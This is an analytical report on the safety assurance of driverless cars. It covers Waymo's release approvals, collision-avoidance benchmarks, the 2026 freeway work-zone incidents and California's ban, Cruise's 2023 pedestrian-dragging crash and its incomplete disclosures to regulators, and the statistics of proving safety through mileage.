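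Each release goes through three tiers of approval. The person responsible for each criterion writes a report on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. According to Peña, the board's members are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the co-chief executives. This separates safety from operations much more than Uber did in Tempe, where the head of operations also managed safety. Still, everyone who signs off works for the company, and at least two of the three board members are also responsible for its commercial success.

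The safety case is meant to check this process. A team separate from the people who run the twelve assessments writes it and asks whether the methods would identify an unsafe release. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case programme and confirmed that it follows industry guidance and an international standard for such arguments. The audit is useful evidence about how Waymo builds its case, but such audits do not test driving abilities such as recognising a row of cones.

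The board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, update a few cars before the rest, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in some cities than in others. A mileage cap limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If cars running a release crash twice as often per mile as Waymo expected but drive half as many miles, the number of crashes stays the same.

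Peña testified that Waymo conducts this review before it updates its software, adds mileage or cars, or opens new territory. New vehicle models go through it too, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Waymo's policy on software is therefore stricter than California's mileage rule, which does not require new supervised miles after an update. Waymo still needs state approval for larger changes, and getting it can take much longer. The DMV approved a new operating area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, in November 2025. The CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's related filing in August 2026, almost nine months later.

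### Tests against a model of an attentive human

Waymo has described its collision avoidance tests more fully than any other part of the method. They compare the software with a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober and always looking at the danger. No real person drives like that all the time, since everyone occasionally glances at the controls or reaches for something.

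Waymo's researchers based NIEON's reactions on recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The model is a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. An observer sees the danger almost at once when a car suddenly swings out, but takes longer to be sure, and so responds later, when the car drifts slowly across the line. For conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, the engineers make the simulated driver respond faster by lowering a. At 30 mph, responding 0.2 seconds sooner gives it an extra 2.7 metres in which to brake.

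The simulated driver also has an advantage that no human has, because the program tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo reported 93% for its own software. NIEON is therefore a demanding benchmark for this kind of emergency, though Waymo designed both the benchmark and the test.

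For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to match or beat NIEON in every group on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision between vehicles counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated chance was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians and cyclists.

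This scoring prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. But within a group, the software can make up for failing a case that NIEON handles by succeeding in one where NIEON crashes. The scenarios are not weighted by how common they are. Unlike the result of Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test, this result cannot be converted into a crash rate.

Waymo runs all the scored tests in simulation. To check the simulator, it repeats about 70 of them on a track with soft dummies. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as the real car has on the track. This is a sensible safeguard, but it covers only encounters that are safe to stage with dummies.

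Reviewers still have to interpret the results. In one release, the software had more simulated collisions than the previous version in a group of pedestrian crossings. The engineers found that the new version braked earlier and harder, while the previous one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version still met the criterion, and Waymo decided that its behaviour was more cautious and needed no further testing. The explanation is plausible, but the decision relied heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

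To check its scenario library against what happened on the road, Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted would have occurred if safety drivers had not taken over, all in conflicts that other road users had started. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle pulled out of a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't considered. Waymo had been testing on roads for more than ten years by then. It added the missing cases, but it may discover the next one in a car with no safety driver to take over.

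In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model of a human driver developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the research behind it. In active inference, a simulated driver keeps predicting what may happen next and chooses the action whose likely results best match its goals, while trying to reduce its uncertainty. Waymo considers ReD more realistic and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

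The tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts, and they leave out failures such as a broken sensor. A better model of the human driver does not change that. A car that drives into a closed lane creates the danger itself, so Waymo has to use its other criteria, particularly those for traffic rules and high-severity situations, to catch that kind of mistake.

### Freeways as a new domain

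Waymo kept its driverless passenger service off freeways for years, although this made many trips slower. Freeways have no crosswalks and few sharp turns, but errors are more serious at freeway speeds. A car at 65 mph needs nearly five times the braking distance of one at 30 mph. Stopping is also a poor response to a breakdown when traffic behind is moving that fast. Waymo therefore fitted its cars with a backup that can take them to the nearest exit if the main computer fails, according to *Waymo is hitting the highway*. The company also coordinated its plans with the highway patrols in California and Arizona.

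High speeds also make closed-course testing harder. Kusano and colleagues, writing about trucks, noted that the platforms carrying soft dummies may be too slow for some highway scenarios, so engineers would have to rely more on simulated sensor data. The same limit presumably applies to cars at freeway speeds. Favarò and colleagues gave freeways as an example of a change that calls for a separate review of whether the company's staff can support the cars and deal with incidents.

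Waymo's employees began taking driverless freeway trips around Phoenix in January 2024. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the first known intrusions came five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
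| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced operational measures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again while it looks for the causes |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway operations begin to resume on 25 June |
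| Late July | Public freeway rides return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass patrol cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public; Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

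Most of the details up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, every one with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. This kind of recall is a software update, and no customer had to bring in a car because Waymo owns the whole fleet.

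Waymo gave the regulator two reasons why its cars had entered freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software did not recognise the zone. At other times it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards and too little on staying out of the zone. Better detection alone would not fix the second problem, because a car may detect the cones and still drive between them.

The update addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. KFBK's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) dates the return of public freeway rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to late July, a month later than the resumption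 date in the recall report. The trips in between were probably for testing or employees.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall in May. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. In both recalls, the car could keep moving into a danger it had detected, or at least had the means to detect. Choosing the right response is harder on a fast road, where stopping abruptly is itself dangerous.

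### California's ban and Waymo's reply

The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were present, despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The department also cited the incident on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

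The order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't avoid it by classifying its freeway trips as tests. The DMV did not restrict driverless service on city streets. Its revised rules allow partial restrictions like this one.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also cites a crash rate well below that of human drivers. The company paused freeway rides in its other markets too, which the order did not require, while it reviewed how the cars performed there. It had offered freeway rides in five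 of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), although Potter counts 15 areas.

Waymo's point about injuries is fair, and 16 known intrusions are few for a service that provides more than half a million rides a week. But an average over all trips is a poor measure of the risk to road workers, who may be standing in a lane they believe is closed. Waymo's own researchers make the same argument. Kusano and colleagues don't want good overall results to conceal poor performance in particular situations, and Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between judging a system by its totals and by single events. By that standard, the company's crash record doesn't answer the DMV's complaint.

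The incidents also clustered by date, with 15 of the 16 intrusions happening on the same day as at least two others. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several may make the same mistake at the same place until someone at the company steps in. A mileage cap or gradual rollout reduces the number of cars exposed to such a fault, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent.

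### Why the corrections did not prevent a repeat

Waymo had tried to correct the problem twice. After the intrusions in Phoenix, it introduced operational measures to better track and respond to freeway closures. Less than a month after the committee's first meeting, seven cars in another state drove between cones into a work area. Tracking planned closures helps only when the information is complete and up to date, and a car still has to interpret the cones correctly when it arrives. The second correction also changed the software, but three cars entered a closure in November anyway. Neither Waymo nor the DMV explained in its public statements which part of the fix had failed.

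Years of supervised driving evidently did not fully expose the problem, probably for several reasons. Road crews lay out each work zone differently and may move the cones overnight, so a car can handle many closures correctly before one confuses it. A safety driver who sees a closed ramp ahead will usually take over well before the car reaches it, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done. A small test fleet also encounters far fewer unusual closures than a commercial service does.

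The fix was difficult to confirm on the road for the same reason. The first intrusion in Waymo's account came five months after public freeway rides began. After the rides returned in late July, just over three months passed before the next intrusion that the DMV cited. Three months without an intrusion would have been unremarkable even if the update had done nothing. The number of closures the cars had handled correctly would have been better evidence than elapsed time, especially if it included the layouts that had caused trouble before.

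The incident on Interstate 280 suggests another explanation, that Waymo may have defined the problem too narrowly. The June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it might not have helped a car behind a patrol vehicle on an open freeway. Cones, closure signs and patrol cars holding back traffic all mean that a road drivers could normally use is temporarily off limits. Fixing the cars' response to each signal separately may leave them unprepared for other signals.

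Waymo's monitoring worked in some respects. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after each of the intrusions, on 19 April and 18 May, and restricted freeway driving both times, which is what the twelfth criterion is for. But Waymo then decided for itself when the problem was solved. In November the DMV took over that decision for California. Before lifting the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not published a pass mark, so it and Waymo will have to work out what counts as reliable.

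The DMV gave no timetable, and by early December 2026 Waymo had not announced a return to freeways. Meanwhile, the company has gone back to supervised testing there, with trained specialists at the wheel. Because those specialists should not let a car drive into a live work zone to see what it does, Waymo will have to stage such cases on a closed track or in simulation and show the DMV that the results also apply to a freeway where people are working.

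## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a driverless service that lost its permits

In October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars in the state. Cruise was then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. One of its robotaxis had dragged an injured woman about 20 feet, and the DMV said the company had not disclosed this.

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about four-fifths of it. Cruise began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and charging for these rides in June 2022. It reported very few disengagements for 2022.

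### The vote to expand

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Before the vote, Cruise could give free driverless rides throughout the city but could charge only in some areas and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

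The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarises the city's objections to Cruise. In the last seven months of 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars also blocked buses and light rail vehicles, ran over a fire hose and drove into emergency scenes. By 7 August 2023, driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times, according to SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The city wanted Cruise to expand in steps, after the public had 30 days to examine new data on the cars' readiness.

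The CPUC replied that its rules required a plan for passenger safety but set no threshold for past performance, and that the DMV was responsible for judging how well the cars drove. It called the city's incident reports anecdotes. It also rejected the city's estimate that Cruise's cars had more injury crashes per mile than human drivers, because the estimate was based on only about 790,000 miles. That objection was sound, but so few miles also could not show that Cruise's cars were as safe as human drivers. The commission still credited Cruise with a good safety record.

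A week after the vote, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, and its passenger was hurt. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

### The crash of 2 October

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. On the far side of the intersection, a woman began to cross against the pedestrian signal.

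Cruise (2024) later filed the findings of two outside investigators with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. The table follows Koopman's timeline, which draws mainly on Exponent's analysis.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating |
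| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, then stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
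| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | It pulls forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, then stops again |

The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi had several chances to avoid her or hit her more slowly. It sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. A camera on the robotaxi recorded the collision, but the robotaxi kept its speed and soon lost track of her.

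Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph under hard braking takes about 13 feet, which left the car roughly a third of a second to respond. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), by a CPUC analyst, reproduces a blog post in which Cruise said its car had responded within 460 milliseconds, faster than most human drivers. Few people could have done better in that last second, but a driver who had just seen a woman struck in the next lane might well have started braking two seconds earlier.

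### Why pulling over did harm

Cruise's software could reach the minimal risk condition that California requires by stopping at once, pulling out of the lane, or clearing a junction before stopping. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But if a person is under the car, the only safe choice is to stay still.

The robotaxi responded wrongly because its software located the impact using the same tracking of nearby objects that had just failed. The software had tracked the woman only intermittently, and the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors, so it recorded a side impact. According to Cruise, a mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this and tried to pull over.

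The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the software interpreted as a faulty wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

Exponent found no broken hardware or software, but conceded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise's stranded cars had encouraged the company to clear traffic lanes quickly, which is plausible, though he has no direct evidence for it. Waiting for a remote assistant would have blocked one lane briefly, a minor disruption compared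 with the risk of moving.

Supervised testing reveals little about what a car does after a collision, because the safety driver will normally have taken over. More driving would not have helped much either, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Cruise had simulated people lying on the ground, but not this sequence of events, which it called exceedingly rare.

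A pedestrian trapped under a car is a foreseeable result of a collision, even though this sequence of events was unusual. Engineers could have tested for it without predicting how the person would get there. They could have put a dummy under a stationary car on a closed track and checked that the car did not move.

On the morning of 3 October, after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested simulating a Cruise car in the Nissan's place. The company later announced that the simulated car had avoided the woman. That result may be correct, but it is irrelevant to why the real car moved with her underneath.

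### The remote staff

Nobody was watching the car continuously. Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One operator later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, according to a Cruise employee's interview notes. The connection worked as intended, but the car could move without the operators' permission.

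Cruise also responded poorly after the crash. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander did, and the first responders then spoke to the remote staff through the car and told them to keep it still. The remote staff described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise did not upgrade it to a major one until two hours after the crash. Cruise had a set of written instructions for such an emergency, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned them as "too manually intensive".

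At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer examined data from the remote centre and told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. One contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood hours earlier. Cruise's contractors therefore had this information well before the staff preparing statements for journalists and regulators did.

A company can rehearse this kind of emergency by staging a collision on a track while its regular remote staff are on duty. Koopman notes that the investigators' reports mention no such training.

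He also argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car would have stopped it from moving. He is probably right about this crash, but the same could be said of many crashes in any driverless service. His follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also mentions the cheaper precaution of making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian.

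### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions. Its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of the meetings.

| Audience | What happened on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept freezing and cut out after the first impact | That afternoon |
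| DMV and highway patrol | Most of the Cruise staff present say they played the full video, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | They watched the full video several times, noticed the second movement and asked about it | Shown at the meeting |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned; its official says he offered to show the video, and Kong says he did not | 19 October |
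| Journalists | They saw a clip that left out the dragging | Cruise decided not to share it |

The meeting with city officials suggests that the video was clear enough when it played properly. But Cruise's staff knew that it had not always played properly. After the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again. While preparing for that meeting, the deputy general counsel had called the movement the "biggest issue".

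Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the form calls for details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the deputy general counsel, who did know, approved it. Cruise added the dragging to its third report in November, after GM urged it to. Cruise also concluded that it did not have to report the crash to the DMV in writing, because that requirement covered only cars operating under testing permits and this one was operating under a deployment permit. The DMV's 2026 rules extended the requirement to cars operating under deployment permits.

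Cruise also told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The communications team did not know this was wrong when it drafted the statement, but kept using the statement for hours after senior staff had learned the truth.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, so its account of who knew what is valuable. Its conclusion about intent is weaker, because Cruise and GM were its clients and it interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) also noted the firm's own caveats, including that its document review was unfinished and that it could not interview some staff.

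Luu argues that this kind of conduct is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. If so, regulators cannot rely on companies to volunteer information, and should specify which facts they must report without being asked.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) said in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts, even unintentionally. This standard suits safety regulation because an official who hasn't heard about the dragging cannot assess it, whatever the reason for the omission.

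### The suspension and the closure

Engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the service ran for three more weeks.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It had determined that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but it soon paused all its driving nationwide. In November it recalled 950 driving systems to install software that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October.

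The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and eventually agreed to pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission makes it less likely that the omissions were just errors of judgement.

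The crisis led Vogt to resign, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise returned to supervised driving in 2024 but never resumed driverless rides.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and focus on driver assistance for privately owned cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash also contributed to the closure, because it had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road for more than a year while Waymo was expanding.

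## What hundreds of millions of driverless miles can prove

San Francisco based its estimate of Cruise's injury crash rate on only about 790,000 miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than people do on city streets, although the size of the reduction depends on which people and streets they are compared with. Deaths are so rare that this mileage can't settle whether the cars are involved in fewer of them.

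### The shortest possible proof

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety by mileage alone. They started with the most favourable case, in which nobody dies.

Suppose human drivers have R deaths per mile. A fleet with the same rate would have a chance of 1 − R of completing one mile without a death, and a chance of (1 − R)ⁿ of completing n miles. Because R is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Rn). The longer the fleet drives without a death, the harder it is to put the record down to luck. To claim with confidence C that the fleet's true rate is below R, its developer needs the chance of such luck to be no more than 1 − C:

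e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so n is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now drives as many miles in about six weeks as those cars would in a year.

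The 95% describes the test and not the cars. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still pass one time in 20.

More recent death rates change the distance only slightly. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest of its recent figures, is 0.99, which raises the distance to 303 million. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026, which lowers the distance to 267 million.

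### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Once a fleet has had some deaths, its developer has to show that human drivers would have had more over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and this fleet 43, a gap of about 11. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, which for 43 is 6.6. At 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times 6.6, which is also about 11. The fleet passes only if it has no more deaths than its average, so it has a 50% chance.

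To raise that chance to 80%, the calculation needs a second margin:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

H is the human death rate per mile, λ is the fleet's, and 0.842 is the extra margin. A fleet 20% better than human drivers would need 11.3 billion miles to prove it. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are disproportionately hard to prove, and a fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles. The 20% case takes 11.2 billion miles at the 2025 death rate and 12.5 billion at the lower rate for early 2026, since deaths accumulate more slowly on safer roads.

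Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so assessing their rates takes far less driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence, using American rates for 2013.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate below the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
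| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are also easier to detect than small ones. In 2020 Waymo had 6.1 million supervised miles to analyse, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* judged this enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but not in severe ones.

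Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. They recommended other methods, including accelerated tests of the kind Mcity uses, and expected pilot services to supply some of the evidence. Waymo's record has grown in roughly this way, with the strongest evidence about its cars coming from a public service already running.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

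Waymo's latest analysis, announced in September 2026, covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Worst outcome | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
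| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes on its Safety Impact hub web page. The intervals apply Poisson limits to Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as exact. Chance cannot explain the reductions, even for serious injuries, where the count of three crashes could easily have been one or eight. But the intervals do not account for errors in the human benchmark, which are now a larger source of uncertainty than chance.

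Waymo builds that benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, including only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own car in a collision, so the per-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. Counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the national human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

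To match the roads more closely, Waymo then divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For example, if people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark becomes 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1.0 would then be 79% below the benchmark, compared with 64% below the unadjusted human average.

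The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 estimated for human drivers, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead.

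### The insurers' independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. For most of that time, companies had to report almost any contact, including incidents that human drivers seldom report to the police, such as a scraped undercarriage or a parking gate coming down on the car.

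The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. General Motors and Cruise, for example, both reported Cruise's crashes. Removing these records left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that occurred when a person had been driving, or that were not really crashes. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

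For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those 89, over about 50 million miles of driving.

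The table compares these 64 crashes with crashes that human drivers reported in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The intervals for individual cities use the same approximation as before, and the overall interval comes from the study.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
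| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

Austin's result is almost no evidence of how well Waymo drives there, because one crash more or less would have changed the rate by half. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco comes mostly from minor crashes. Arizona's reporting threshold is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which may raise the crash rate for human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 76% lower in San Francisco, but these figures are based on only seven and five Waymo crashes.

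The overall figure could also be misleading because Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they had kept only the 25 definite driverless crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate. If they had kept all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, it would have been 83% above the human rate. The second comparison would be unfair because it would count every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that drivers reported.

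Even so, the filter would have to be very wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 crashes, nearly half of the 308 they excluded. Some evidence in the reports supports their judgements. Police involvement was recorded in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of those they did not.

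### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo chose the benchmark for its own analysis, which is a fair reason for suspicion. The company replies that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a better check because Teoh and Kidd chose a different method and found a similar pattern. It is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and both had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

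The two human benchmarks differ considerably. The table sets Waymo's latest injury crash rates against both of them, in crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | IIHS's human rate, 2021–2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
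| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |

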